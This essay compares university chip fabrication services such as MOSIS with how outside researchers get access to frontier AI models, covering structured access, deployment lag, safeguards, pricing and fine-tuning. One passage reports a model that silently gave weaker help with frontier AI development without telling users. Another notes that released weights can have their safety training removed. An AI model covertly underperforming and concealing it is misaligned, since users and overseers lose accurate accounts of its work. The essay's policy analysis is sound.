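# Shared chip fabrication programs as models for outside researchers' access to frontier AI

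## The access problem in chipmaking and in AI

Shared chip fabrication programs let universities and small companies obtain custom chips without owning a factory. The best known is MOSIS, an American service that opened in 1981. In the same decade, rival chipmakers formed consortia to pay jointly for research. Researchers outside the leading AI companies now face a problem that seems similar. A handful of companies own the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models, and each company decides which outsiders may test, examine or work with its systems. Chipmakers have more than forty years of experience in giving outsiders access to scarce, closely guarded facilities, and some of their arrangements may suit AI.

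### From design to packaged chip

A chip is a small piece of silicon that carries many transistors and the wiring between them. Engineers use software to lay out the circuit as a stack of flat patterns, one for each layer. A mask maker turns each pattern into a mask, an opaque plate with transparent areas. The masks for all the layers form a mask set. In the chip factory, or fab, machines shine light through a mask to print its pattern on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon with a light-sensitive coating. The fab then etches material away, deposits new material or implants atoms that change how the silicon conducts, and repeats the cycle for each layer. A saw cuts the finished wafer into dies, each with one copy of the circuit, and a packaging firm seals each die in a plastic or ceramic case with metal contacts.

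Much of the expense of chipmaking comes before the first chip is made. In 2006 a single mask cost between $250 and $100,000, and a complete set could need as many as 30. A set made entirely of the most expensive masks would have cost $3 million, though real sets mix cheap and expensive ones. The customer pays for the masks whether the order is for ten chips or ten million. A phone maker can spread that cost over its sales, but a doctoral student who wants ten chips to test an idea has no sales to cover it.

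According to USC Viterbi's *MOSIS Free-Chips-for-Students Program Nears Quarter Century Mark* (2005), the roughly 850 student chips that MOSIS produced in 2003 would have cost $6.7 million at market price, or nearly $8,000 each. Such prices hurt teaching as well as research. The University of Utah's dean of engineering recalled that many chip design courses would not have existed without MOSIS.

To get chips made, a university without a fab needs money, a foundry (a company that makes chips to other people's designs) willing to take a tiny order, and the foundry's process design kit (the files and rules that describe what the process can make). The US National Science Foundation gathered 51 people in December 2020 to discuss these needs. The agenda covered foundry access, design tools and ready-made circuit blocks (NSF 2021).

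### Shared wafers and shared research

A multi-project wafer (MPW) service places many customers' designs on one wafer, so they split the price of one mask set and one production run. An intermediary collects the designs, checks them, arranges them side by side and sends the combined job to a foundry. Each customer gets back the dies that carry its circuit. DARPA, the US defense research agency, paid for one such service, MOSIS. Its *MOSIS semiconductor service* describes the benefit as "decoupling researchers" from the need to have direct access to a fab and to negotiate the complexities of production. USC ISI, the University of Southern California institute behind MOSIS, still offers MPW runs through a successor, MOSIS 2.0.

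Members of an industry consortium share research rather than wafer space. Rival companies fund a common body, choose problems that none of them wants to solve alone, and receive the results on agreed terms. Fourteen American chipmakers founded SEMATECH in 1987, with federal money as well as their own, to improve manufacturing methods. The Semiconductor Research Corporation, founded in 1982, spends its members' money on university research. The members get an early look at the results and the students, and the professors get funding and industry contacts, but a grant does not by itself get a professor's design fabricated.

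### What an outside AI researcher lacks

A large language model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that a company adjusts during training and that determine how the model responds. Activations are the intermediate values the model computes while processing a particular input. Gradients measure how a small change in each weight would alter some score of the output, and training uses them to decide which way to adjust the weights. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that many models write out before an answer, and companies often hide it from customers.

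Anyone who has the weights and enough computers to run them can inspect or change all of this. Most outsiders don't have the weights. They reach a frontier model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the provider's computers and receive replies, and the provider decides what those replies contain.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named this kind of arrangement. Its argument starts from the fact that a model is both information and a tool. Once a developer has published the weights, anyone can copy them, remove the safety features by further training and pass them on, and the developer cannot take them back. An API lets the developer offer use of the tool without giving away the information. Withholding part of the software does not achieve the same thing. Microsoft researchers who worried about offensive output from their chatbot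 DialoGPT released the model without the code that produces text. Users could do nothing with the model as released, but those who found substitute code online had full use of it.

Structured access therefore limits who may use the model and for what, and also limits modifying or reproducing it. Shevlane thought researchers could still study the model under these controls. A researcher could upload an analysis tool for the developer to run on the private model, or trusted researchers could get deeper access if they promised not to share anything that would help someone rebuild it.

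How much access outside researchers need depends on their work. External evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, measure what a model can do and how it behaves. They need many outputs, often from a version without the public safeguards, because a refusal hides whether the model can do the task. Researchers who study a model's internals want to know why it behaves as it does, so they read its activations, compute gradients or fine-tune it to see what changes. Other groups want to use the model to write code and run experiments, as the company's own staff do. An ordinary API is enough for them if it offers the company's best model.

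*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, supports the distinction. Drawing on earlier publications and interviews with AI researchers, it concludes that insufficient access often limits research and that the access required varies greatly between research areas.

### Five causes of the gap

In *Model access for third-parties*, a July post on the forum LessWrong, Nardo (2026) used the term "model access gap" for the difference between what AI company staff can use and what outsiders can use. The post is mostly about models as research tools. Nardo argued that equal access would let outside groups direct billions of dollars' worth of AI labor at making AI go well, and might help them more than a tenfold increase in staff. The post lists five possible causes of the gap, in decreasing order of expected severity: non-release,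 deployment lag, safeguards, cost and rate limits, and the lack of techniques such as fine-tuning. Some of these have eased since July and others have worsened.

Non-release, in which a company keeps its best model to itself or a few chosen partners, was an acute problem when Nardo wrote. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that in late June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the Trump administration. Anthropic had taken its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline after a federal directive against their use by foreign nationals, and had just won permission to return Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Nardo guessed that models of this strength would reach the public within weeks, but found it plausible that no later generation would.

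That fear has not come true. Fable went back on sale, its successor Fable 5.2 is generally available, and OpenAI now directs ordinary API customers to its GPT-6 models. But both companies still have internal models that they have not released. NPR reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that staff of four outside organizations are to see some of OpenAI's internal models, on terms that critics call narrow. In October, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic had given METR employee-level access to internal systems. Other outside researchers have to wait for a release. Government bodies may not get early access either. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute would not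 get to test the two companies' new models.

Deployment lag is the time between a model's first use inside the company and its release. Nardo worries that a lag of constant length may put outsiders further and further behind. Let U(t) be the factor by which the best internal model at time t speeds up research, and let δ be the lag. The insiders' advantage is U(t) / U(t − δ). With δ fixed, this ratio stays constant if U grows exponentially and rises if U grows faster than that. Nardo illustrates this with figures from a forecast, the AI Futures model. With a three-month lag, insiders would be ahead by a factor of 1.4 in June 2028 (a speed-up of 2.8 against 2), about 9 in February 2029 (84 against 9) and about 20 in May 2029 (1,700 against 84). These are projections for software research, and Nardo expects them to overstate the gap, because models will probably help less in the fields where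 outsiders work.

The lag is real, though its length in December 2026 is uncertain. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one case. Staff who had limited use of a model built for long tasks saw failures that the existing tests had missed. The company paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited use. A delay for that purpose is easy to defend, but it also means that insiders were the first to see a new kind of failure and be able to study it. Government review may lengthen such delays. O'Brien reported that an executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary scheme under which federal officials can vet a model for up to 30 days before release.

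Nardo was optimistic about safeguards, having seen no complaints from outside safety researchers that refusals were blocking their work, but some replies did complain about safeguards. One researcher wrote that cybersecurity safeguards had become a huge issue for work on AI control (methods for keeping untrustworthy models in check). A METR employee wrote that being permanently subject to Fable's safeguards would badly hurt METR's ability to measure how well models do AI research. This evidence is anecdotal and mixed. Another commenter had put about two million tokens (words or pieces of words) of interpretability work through Fable without a refusal.

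The safeguard that caused the most anger applied to AI research itself. When Fable 5 appeared in June, Anthropic had set it to give less effective help with frontier language model development, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and after protests it told Fortune (2026) that it would make the intervention visible. That change does not settle which research counts as frontier development. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an essay on the episode, points out that the border between frontier development and other AI research, including much alignment research, is unclear.

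That limit may or may not still apply in Fable 5.2, but other safeguards do. Flagged questions on cybersecurity and biology go to less capable models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Mythos as the same underlying model as Fable, available by application to organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research, but does not name alignment research as an eligible field.

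The price per token has fallen. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, a fifth less than for Fable 5.1. An experiment that generated a billion output tokens would still cost $40,000. That is a lot for a university group but little for a large foundation, which fits Nardo's view that philanthropists could cover rising bills if companies sold access without a markup. Lower prices do not raise rate limits, which cap how much a customer can use in a given time.

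Access to fine-tuning, by contrast, has narrowed. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning service in May 2026 to organizations that had never used it, and in July to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From January 6, 2027, the remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs. Nardo put this cause last, reasoning that a model already tuned for a company's internal tasks will do most outside tasks well too. That is reasonable for someone who wants a research assistant, but losing access to fine-tuning is a serious loss for someone who studies models. A commenter on the post made a similar objection, rating access for study about as important as access for use. The same commenter expected companies to build safer fine-tuning services eventually, because they will want systems that stay secure even against their own employees, and such systems would be cheaper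 to open to outsiders.

### An argument by analogy

Shevlane compared structured access with DNA synthesis, where laboratories that print DNA to order have to screen requests in case a customer is building a weapon. That comparison concerns misuse. Shared chip fabrication is relevant to a different problem, which is how to make a facility useful to many small users with little money when its owner has secrets to protect and bigger customers to serve. The comparison with AI model access is an analogy, and an arrangement that worked for chips may not work for models.

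A feature of the chip programs therefore carries over to AI only if the problem it solved in chipmaking also exists in AI and the conditions it relied on hold there. A foundry can accept strangers' designs partly because the customer supplies the thing under study and takes away finished chips, which reveal far less about the process than the foundry's own recipes would. A researcher who uses a frontier model as a tool is in a similar position, since they submit a task and receive an answer. But a researcher who studies the model's internals is asking to examine the provider's own product. The activations might help a rival copy the model, and the findings might embarrass the company that granted access.

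## How MOSIS turned emailed designs into chips

A foundry can make an outsider's chip only if the design is in a form its machines can use. In the mid-1970s, few people outside the chip companies could produce such a design. Kuan and West (2020), in *Interfaces, Modularity and Ecosystem Emergence*, write that the leading firms both designed and made their chips, using design files that only their own factories could read. Each firm also kept secret its design rules, which set the minimum widths and spacings of the shapes on each layer, so outsiders did not know what to draw. MOSIS grew out of university courses that tried to teach chip design despite these obstacles.

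### Courses that needed a factory

Carver Mead, a Caltech professor and a consultant to Intel, began teaching circuit design in the early 1970s. According to *The MPC Adventures* (Conway, 1981), even students with no background in transistor physics completed rather ambitious projects, which suggested that simpler design methods might be possible.

DARPA wanted to know what chip research it should fund, so it commissioned a six-month study from Ivan Sutherland, Mead and Thomas Everhart, which RAND published in 1976 as *Basic Limitations in Microcircuit Fabrication Technology*. The three expected serious international competition within a few years and thought a commanding American lead was very important for defense. Their recommendations included research on making smaller devices and on measuring how well silicon and mask materials hold their dimensions. They also urged research on design,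 because no existing method could cope with the complexity of the chips that smaller transistors would allow. Conway (2012), in *Reminiscences of the VLSI Revolution*, singles out this last recommendation, which mattered most for MOSIS.

In 1976 a group at Caltech and another at PARC, Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, began to look for such a method. Lynn Conway, a computer architect at PARC, worked out a short set of design rules that suited many companies' processes. She and Mead explained them in a textbook, *Introduction to VLSI Systems* (VLSI stands for very large-scale integration, which means putting very many transistors on one chip). The design work went well, but getting chips made was hard. Mead's contacts sometimes found room for a design on a company's production line, but each line had its own paperwork and technical requirements, and a prototype could take many months.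 Conway compared this to a publishing trade in which only writers employed by the printing plant could get into print.

In the fall of 1978 Conway taught a course at MIT to test the method. Its 32 students spent seven weeks on lectures and seven on designing their own chips. On December 6 Conway sent the last design files over the ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet, to colleagues at PARC, who merged 19 projects into one layout. A commercial firm made the masks, a Hewlett-Packard research laboratory made the wafers, and PARC shipped the packaged chips to MIT on January 18. One student's chip, which rotated and mirrored images, worked completely. Guy Steele's microprocessor for the programming language LISP came close, with three wiring errors.

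Other universities wanted to offer the course, and Conway and Mead disagreed about how students there should get chips. Mead thought each university should deal directly with mask makers and fabs, as Caltech did. Conway objected that this relied on undocumented personal expertise and could not spread to a dozen universities by the next fall. She wanted a central server that would exchange messages with the designers and prepare all their files for manufacture together. Her colleagues Alan Bell and Martin Newell wrote the software. The first run, MPC79 (for "multi-project chip"), included 82 projects by 124 designers at about a dozen universities, and PARC shipped the chips 29 days after the deadline.

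Bell still read every message from the users of that run. Conway considered what the team learned from these messages an important result, because nobody had been able to predict which messages designers and the system would need to exchange. With that knowledge, programmers could automate the exchange. The next run, in the spring of 1980, was about twice as big, with 171 projects from some 250 designers at 15 universities and research organizations. It needed five mask sets and took about six weeks.

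DARPA gave the service a permanent home at USC's Information Sciences Institute (ISI), which supported itself through grants and contracts. According to a history by the Good Science Project, DARPA chose ISI because it had often done work for the agency that fell between applied research and running programs, and a brokerage needed both research knowledge and the organization of a company. ISI's annual reports, quoted in *MOSIS in the 1980s* (2025), show that it accepted designs for a first run in August 1980. Eight organizations sent 65 projects, which ISI packed onto 18 kinds of die. After debugging, the system became operational in January 1981.

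### One order from start to finish

The service's manual, USC/Information Sciences Institute's *The MOSIS System* (1984), contains a sample order from an imaginary naval designer called Olive, who wants a chip to process sonar data. *MOSIS* (1981), a conference talk by Danny Cohen and George Lewicki, two of the people who ran the service, had already described how it worked internally.

Olive, who already has permission to use the service, emails a request to open a project. She gives her name, account and password and describes the chip: the type of manufacturing process, the range of feature sizes she will accept, and the number of pads (the metal contacts that carry signals on and off the chip). She gets back a project number. Requests had to follow a strict format "because machines, not people, read them," Cohen and Lewicki wrote.

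Next she sends the design itself in Caltech Intermediate Form (CIF), a text format that describes each layer of a chip as a set of shapes. One line of the file names a layer, such as metal, and the lines after it place boxes or wires on that layer at given coordinates. No chip company owned the format, so a designer could prepare a file without knowing which factory would receive it. Olive also states the chip's size and adds a checksum, a number computed from the file's contents. If the checksum does not match on arrival, the network has garbled the file.

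The software checks that the file follows CIF syntax and that its size and pads match what Olive declared. If it finds only 23 of her 24 pads, it deletes the file, and she has to send a complete corrected version. It does not check whether the shapes obey the design rules or whether the circuit will do what she wants. The USC/Information Sciences Institute manual compares the service to a publisher of conference proceedings, who prints the pages exactly as the authors supply them, without correcting the spelling.

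This division of labor made automatic checking easy but left the difficult work to the universities. Caltech's designers used an estimated 1,000 hours or more of computer time on a chip called MOSAIC before submitting it, and the chip worked the first time.

Once her file has passed, Olive sends a separate request for fabrication, and her design joins a queue. When the run closes, the software packs the designs together. Small projects from the same organization usually share a die, and many kinds of die share a wafer. A wafer commonly carried more than 100 projects. Olive receives the identifier M79HED1, which means the first project on die ED of run M79H.

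The software then translates each die into the format used by the machines that draw masks with an electron beam. The mask maker receives these files with a "job deck," a much smaller file that specifies which pattern goes where on the wafer. An early wafer with 18 kinds of die and six layers needed more than 100 pattern files, which made mistakes easy. Cohen and Lewicki described a run in which someone at the mask shop retyped the job deck by hand and swapped one layer between two dies. The wafers passed all the electrical tests because both dies carried identical test patterns.

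MOSIS owned no fab. In the early days, its staff drove the finished masks a few miles across Silicon Valley to a contractor, going slowly to avoid breaking them. When they considered a new contractor, they asked whether the company could support MOSIS's own design rules. They also specified five electrical properties for the wafers. They left the rest to the contractor, trusting that a reputable one would be competent. If wafers met all five requirements and still did not work, MOSIS planned to stop using that production line without investigating why.

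The contractor probes the finished wafers, touching fine needles to test contacts on the surface to measure currents and voltages. MOSIS then takes the same measurements on its own test structures and posts the results online. It also tests some larger circuits, nicknamed canaries, to compare factories' defect rates. Packagers then take dies from the best wafers and wire each die's pads to the pins of a case.

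Olive receives 25 chips with the measurements from the run. She reports that 23 work at full speed and that the two failures came from the same position on different wafers, which makes her suspect a flaw in the mask. MOSIS used such reports to evaluate its suppliers.

### How many copies to make

Dust and other manufacturing defects ruin some dies on every wafer, so MOSIS made several copies of each design. According to the Good Science Project, it made enough for a 90% chance of a working chip. If each copy has probability y (the yield) of being free of defects, and copies fail independently, then all n copies fail with probability (1 − y)^n, and the chance of at least one good copy is 1 − (1 − y)^n. At a yield of 50%, three copies give a chance of 87.5% and four give 93.8%, so a design would need four copies.

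Cohen and Lewicki announced a stricter target, a better than 90% chance of at least two good dies. That chance is 1 − (1 − y)^n − n·y·(1 − y)^(n − 1), where the last term is the chance that exactly one copy works. At a yield of 50%, meeting this target takes seven copies.

| Yield of a single copy | Copies for a 90% chance of one good die | Copies for a 90% chance of two |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 4 |
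| 50% | 4 | 7 |
| 20% | 11 | 18 |

Large designs need more copies, because a larger area is more likely to contain a defect. They therefore use more wafer space, both because each copy is bigger and because there are more of them. If all of a designer's copies happened to be defective, MOSIS could make the die again a few weeks later.

The calculation is weak because it assumes that copies fail independently. The error at the mask shop would have spoiled every copy of both designs, however many there were. MOSIS dealt with failures of that kind by repeating the run, usually with a different contractor. Extra copies didn't help against design errors either, because even a perfectly made copy has the design's faults.

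### Volume, speed and notable chips

In January 1981 Cohen and Lewicki expected to handle more than a thousand projects by the end of the year, but the actual number was far lower. The Good Science Project gives 258 wafers for 1981 and 1,790 for 1985. These are almost certainly counts of designs, because a wafer held dozens of designs and MOSIS 2.0's history reports 1,706 designs in the year to June 1985.

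A DARPA table reproduced in *MOSIS in the 1980s* lists a total of 12,201 projects for the decade. The yearly number grew unevenly, falling to about 1,400 in 1987 and then rising to nearly 1,900 in 1989. The total since 1981 later passed 60,000.

Accounts of the turnaround time differ. The Good Science Project says the average fell from about ten weeks to about eight over the 1980s, whereas ISI's annual report for 1983 gives 30 to 35 days. DARPA gives a range of four to ten weeks, which covers both, and ISI's figure may describe a good run rather than a typical one. By any of these figures, MOSIS was no faster than MPC79, which took 29 days. The wait was partly deliberate, because a longer one brought more projects into each run and lowered the price for everyone.

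*MOSIS 2.0 Revives a Legacy*, an article by Gruet on the successor's own website, credits the original service with Berkeley's first RISC processor (a "reduced instruction set computer," built around a small set of simple instructions), Stanford's MIPS processors and the "geometry engines" of the computer maker Silicon Graphics. Part of the credit for the geometry engines, which were graphics chips, belongs to the MPC79 run. Jim Clark, a Stanford professor who learned chip design at PARC, made the first one on that run, a year before MOSIS opened. Conway writes that Clark launched Silicon Graphics on the basis of that work.

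The trial runs produced other notable chips. Ron Rivest of MIT, a co-inventor of RSA encryption, designed an RSA chip for the spring 1980 run. Two Stanford participants in MPC79, Forest Baskett and Andreas Bechtolsheim, later became famous as architects of the SUN workstation, though Conway does not claim that the workstation grew out of their class projects.

### Did MOSIS split the chip industry?

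Many of today's largest chip companies, including Nvidia, design chips and leave the manufacturing to foundries. Kuan and West argue that public spending on the Mead–Conway methods, and then on MOSIS, caused this split. If they are right, a service for researchers can reshape the industry that supplies it, and a comparable service for AI models might do the same. If the split would have happened anyway, MOSIS is evidence only about the effects on research and teaching.

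Their argument is about modularity, which means dividing a complex task into parts that meet at a simple interface, so that different firms can do different parts. An established firm often has little reason to create such an interface, since it may let in specialized competitors. Carmakers, for example, explored modular production and then went back to their old structure. Chipmaking in the 1970s fits this pattern. Calma, which owned the leading file format for chip layouts, refused to share it with Caltech. But the armed forces had a reason to pay for an open interface, because they wanted designs that any of several suppliers could manufacture. MOSIS then showed on a large scale that people without a fab could design working chips.

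In 1987, Morris Chang founded the Taiwanese company TSMC, the first foundry to make only other firms' designs. Mead's student Marina Chen, who came from Taiwan, had written to an official there about the foundry idea, and she and Mead visited Taiwan in the winter of 1981–82. Chang later said his reading of Mead was the basis for the company. Kuan and West point out that the split between design and manufacturing was not obvious in advance. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, many observers expected the industry to consolidate into a few firms that did everything.

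The link depends on Mead's ideas, however, and Mead (1979) was already calling for a "clean, standard interface" between many small design groups and a few advanced fabs two years before MOSIS opened. He noted that fabrication was becoming more and more capital-intensive. This growing need for capital did not depend on DARPA, and it gave companies more and more reason to share factories.

Custom chips also attracted commercial interest. At the conference where they presented MOSIS, Cohen and Lewicki said they were pleasantly surprised by how many organizations already offered custom chip services. Another speaker, Wetlesen (1981), saw a need for new kinds of companies to make custom chips quickly.

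Kuan and West acknowledge that many chip firms did some work for outside customers in the early 1980s. They reply that this was no substitute for a real foundry, because the capacity disappeared whenever a firm's own products sold well and manufacturers wanted rights in the designs they made. But those drawbacks also gave an entrepreneur a reason to start a dedicated foundry, with or without MOSIS. By his own account, Chang's reason was that he had seen designers who wanted to start companies but could not raise the money for a fab. TSMC needed capital from the Taiwanese government and the Dutch company Philips. Chang also said that Mead had never proposed a foundry without products of its own.

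The Good Science Project considers a related objection, that any infrastructure program looks good in hindsight if its field happens to boom. It replies that another DARPA program of the period, which acquired computers for researchers, served the same booming field but does not have the same reputation for success. This is a fair defense of how ISI ran MOSIS, but it does not show that the boom, or the split, depended on MOSIS.

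About 98% of the customers had funding from DARPA, the National Science Foundation or the Defense Department, so the service must have done little manufacturing for commercial firms. Any large effect on the industry must have come through its example and the people it trained. The effect of the training could have been considerable. More than 80 universities taught the Mead–Conway methods in the 1980–81 school year, up from about 12 the year before. Their graduates had learned to design chips without belonging to a company that made them, and Chang needed customers of that kind. The courses and MOSIS together probably made the split happen sooner, but the history of a single industry cannot show that they were necessary.

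## Dividing the cost of a run

MOSIS chips were affordable because designers split the cost of each run and government agencies paid most designers' shares. It helps to distinguish the two when looking for an equivalent in AI, because sharing lowers the cost of a study, while a subsidy only changes who pays for it.

### The price of a share

Most of the cost of a small run is fixed. The mask maker and the fab charge about the same whether the wafer carries one design or a hundred. Call this fixed cost F, and let s be the fraction of the available area that one user's design takes up. If the service sells all the area, it breaks even by charging that user F × s. If it sells only a fraction u of the area, the paying users have to cover the empty space as well:

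price = (F × s) / u + packaging

Packaging stays outside the division because each user's chips need their own cases and wiring.

In a hypothetical run with a fixed cost of $60,000, a project needs one twentieth of the wafer. If the wafer is full, the project pays $60,000 × 1/20 = $3,000 plus packaging. If the wafer is only half full, it pays $3,000 / 0.5 = $6,000 plus packaging for identical chips.

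Actual savings at MOSIS were about this large. According to the Good Science Project, a standard research project took up about one twentieth of a wafer, and the average chip often cost a researcher 5–10% of the whole wafer's price. The formula gives the same range, 5% for a full wafer and 10% for one that is half full, though other factors, such as packaging, could also explain the spread. The MOSIS Project's *The MOSIS System* (1984), the manual with Olive's sample order, says the price fell by one to two orders of magnitude, to between 1% and 10% of the original. A price of 1% is plausible for small projects, since some wafers carried more than a hundred projects.

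The cheapest chips cost much less than the average. George Lewicki of MOSIS said in 1988 that a single chip in a 2-micron process (one whose smallest features were two thousandths of a millimeter wide) could cost as little as $258, or about $650 in today's money. That was the price of a tiny design, and on the invented $60,000 run it would buy less than half a percent of a full wafer.

Packaging could cost more than silicon for such designs. Slides that Mason prepared for the United Nations Industrial Development Organization reproduce a MOSIS price list from the late 1980s, with prices of $140 per square millimeter for the 2-micron process and $900 to package 30 chips. A design of 10 square millimeters therefore cost $1,400 for silicon and $900 for packaging. Below about 6.4 square millimeters, packaging cost more than silicon, and sharing the wafer among more users could not reduce the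 packaging cost.

### Who pays for empty space

Somebody has to bear the risk that a run doesn't fill. MOSIS reduced this risk by holding designs until it had enough to fill a run. Later services have used other methods.

IHP, a German research institute with its own fab, passes some of the risk to its users. Grabinski (2025) announced in *Low Cost Open Source MPW Access with IHP 130nm BiCMOS OpenPDK* that designers who published their designs would pay €1,500 per square millimeter on an IHP run, falling to €1,000 if all customers together requested more than 150 square millimeters. Europractice, a European service that sells places on many foundries' runs, adds in its 2026 price list that the higher price requires a total of more than 100 square millimeters. Revenue is €150,000 at either threshold (100 × €1,500 or 150 × €1,000), so IHP may be recovering a fixed cost of about that size, as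 the formula would predict.

Other suppliers wait for enough orders before committing to a run. The American company ChipFoundry confirmed a run in September 2025 once it had enough commitments to cover the foundry's and other suppliers' charges, according to Tiny Tapeout's *ChipFoundry Sky130 Shuttle Confirmed*. (A "shuttle" is a multi-project wafer run.) UMS, which makes specialized radio-frequency chips, may postpone a run if the combined designs cover less than 10 square millimeters. Waiting protects the supplier, but students may not get their chips until after their course ends.

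TSMC's popular runs have the opposite problem of too much demand. Europractice warns that several are "extremely loaded" and advises customers to register early, with a waiting list if necessary. Once a run is full, more customers no longer lower the price. They have to wait, or the foundry adds another run with its own fixed cost.

### Who paid at MOSIS

In 1984 MOSIS had no prices. Its manual described a charging system that programmers had not yet written. Each designer would have a budget within an organization's account, and the software would block any operation that overspent the budget or the account. An administrator could give out budgets totaling more than the account held, assuming that most designers would not spend everything. The manual warned that prolific designers might abuse this.

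The arrangement that followed charged three main groups of customers differently. Defense Department and DARPA contractors mostly got their chips free. Researchers with National Science Foundation (NSF) grants paid out of those grants, and later got the service free too. Companies paid full price, but very few customers did, because 98% were publicly funded. According to MOSIS 2.0's *About Us*, DARPA and NSF began a joint program for university design courses in 1985, and DARPA asked ISI in the fall of 1987 to set up a commercial service for outside customers.

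The "full price" for companies was only roughly what their chips cost to make. Some officials complained that this gave away know-how and infrastructure built with public money.

The program received about $9 million in a twelve-month period in 1987–88. Lewicki reported that 74.3% of expenses went on fabrication, 13.1% on salaries and 11.4% on ISI's overhead. If expenses matched income, these shares were about $6.7 million, $1.2 million and $1.0 million. ISI, the intermediary, used only about a quarter of the money for its own staff and overhead, even though it handled well over a thousand designs.

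Divided among 1,400 to 1,900 projects a year, the $9 million budget comes to roughly $4,700 to $6,400 per project, around twenty times the price of Lewicki's cheapest chip. The Los Angeles Times (1996) reported annual sales of $10 million on 2,200 to 2,300 orders, an average of about $4,400. A professor could fit such a sum into a research grant, but could not easily spend it on every student in a class.

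Public money mattered most for teaching. A National Science Foundation (NSF) award record (1990) shows about $2.06 million going to DARPA for the three years from October 1990. By then more than 140 universities had permission to use MOSIS for teaching, and their design courses had over 5,500 students. If the whole award had gone to those courses, it would have come to about $125 per student per year. Piña (1999) recorded in *Low cost IC prototyping from the MOSIS Service* that the NSF and DARPA paid for class designs from 1985 through 1995.

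MOSIS's customers later changed. In Tech Design Forum's *Share and share alike*, its staff wrote in the 2000s that more than a third of its business came from companies with their own fabs, and almost half from companies with at least 500 employees. Masks had become so expensive that even firms that could afford a whole set preferred to share one for prototypes.

### What academics pay now

Europractice supports more than 600 universities and research institutes. Europractice (2026) reported that its users submitted 753 designs to 14 foundries in 2025. The European Union helps fund the service, and eligible users get discounted prices. The table lists some of the discounted prices for 2026. Each process generation is named in nanometers (nm), with smaller numbers for newer, denser processes.

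| Foundry and process | Smallest area charged | Discounted price for that area |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC 65 nm | 1 mm² | €3,691 |
| TSMC 28 nm | 1 mm² | €8,509 |
| TSMC 16 nm | 1 mm² | €26,592 |
| GlobalFoundries 12 nm | 1 mm² | €33,000 |

The minimum area matters as much as the price per square millimeter. On an ordinary GlobalFoundries 12 nm run, a customer with a discount pays €25,000 per square millimeter but has to buy at least four, so the minimum bill is €100,000. A program for universities and research institutes charges €33,000 per square millimeter, about a third more, but lets them buy just one. A group with a small circuit can therefore take part for €33,000 instead of €100,000.

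Tiny Tapeout, a service for students and hobbyists, divides the cost a second time. It buys space on a shared wafer, fills it with hundreds of very small designs and connects them to a selector circuit. Every customer gets a copy of the same chip and switches on the design they want to test. For a run on IHP's process that closed in September 2025, Tiny Tapeout charged €50 for a tile (the smallest unit of space), €100 for a circuit board with the finished chip and €25 for shipping, or €175 in total (Tiny Tapeout, 2025).

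That was not the full cost, since a German government project paid for the silicon. A later run, submitted to ChipFoundry in November 2025, carried 316 designs and used 98% of its space but still had ChipFoundry as a sponsor, according to Tiny Tapeout's *TTSKY25b heads to ChipFoundry with 316 designs* (2025). Filling the wafer does not by itself make the price low. Tiny Tapeout would now need about 50 times its volume to get the price it paid on the American foundry SkyWater's process before its supplier Efabless shut down. In November 2026 Tiny Tapeout had three runs open, with prices that depended on the run, the size of the design and whether the circuit was analog or digital.

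Another new service, wafer.space, charges $7,000 for 1,000 chips, according to Tiny Tapeout's *Wafer.space*. At $7 each, the chips are good value for a group that wants to distribute them widely, but a doctoral student who needs only ten still pays $7,000.

### Where sharing stops helping

Mask sets have become much more expensive with each generation. MOSIS staff in Tech Design Forum put a set at $500,000 to $600,000 for 130 nm, about $1 million for 90 nm and $1.5 million for 65 nm. A DARPA program manager put a set of 30 to 40 masks at about $3 million, according to Roll Call (2011). A one-twentieth share of $3 million is $150,000, fifty times the share in the invented example. A service could lower the share by finding more users, but fewer groups have the skill and money to design for an advanced process.

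DARPA responded by trying to reduce the fixed cost. It funded a tool that draws patterns directly on the wafer with about a million small electron beams, so that a run would need no masks. The Defense Department often wanted only a few thousand copies of a chip, too few to justify the price of a mask set.

Sharing a wafer does not reduce the cost of design. A teaching example from the University of Cambridge includes $1.25 million for ten hardware engineers for six months, $4 million for 20 software engineers for a year and $3 million for a 45 nm mask set, a total of $8.25 million before any wafers are made. If the team shared the masks and paid only a twentieth of their cost, the total would fall by just 35%, to $5.4 million, because the engineers would still cost $5.25 million.

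Part of the engineers' work is verification, which is simulating and checking a design to find mistakes before the chip is made. If the ten hardware engineers spent just an eighth of their time on it, that would cost more than the team's $150,000 share of the masks. A university can use students instead of salaried engineers, but the students still need time and software. Each group needs its own licenses for commercial design tools. Discounts on these licenses help, but they come from the software company or a public subsidy, not from sharing a wafer.

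Even the intermediary's checking costs more as the number of designs grows. Europractice charges an extra $1,000 or €1,000 on several foundries' runs when a customer combines four or more independent designs in one submission. Combining designs saves silicon, but the intermediary still has to check each one.

### The costs of an outside AI study

A frontier model resembles a finished mask set in one respect. The company has already spent the money to train it, and one more user does not make training any more expensive. A company may still want outsiders to contribute to that cost, as its commercial customers do, but it would have spent the money with or without them. The new costs of an outside study fall into three groups:

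- **Hosting:** the processors that hold the model in memory, ready to use.
- **The study's own computing:** the work of running its prompts, recording activations or fine-tuning.
- **The engagement:** lawyers' time on a contract, security checks, and staff who set up accounts, answer questions and review results.

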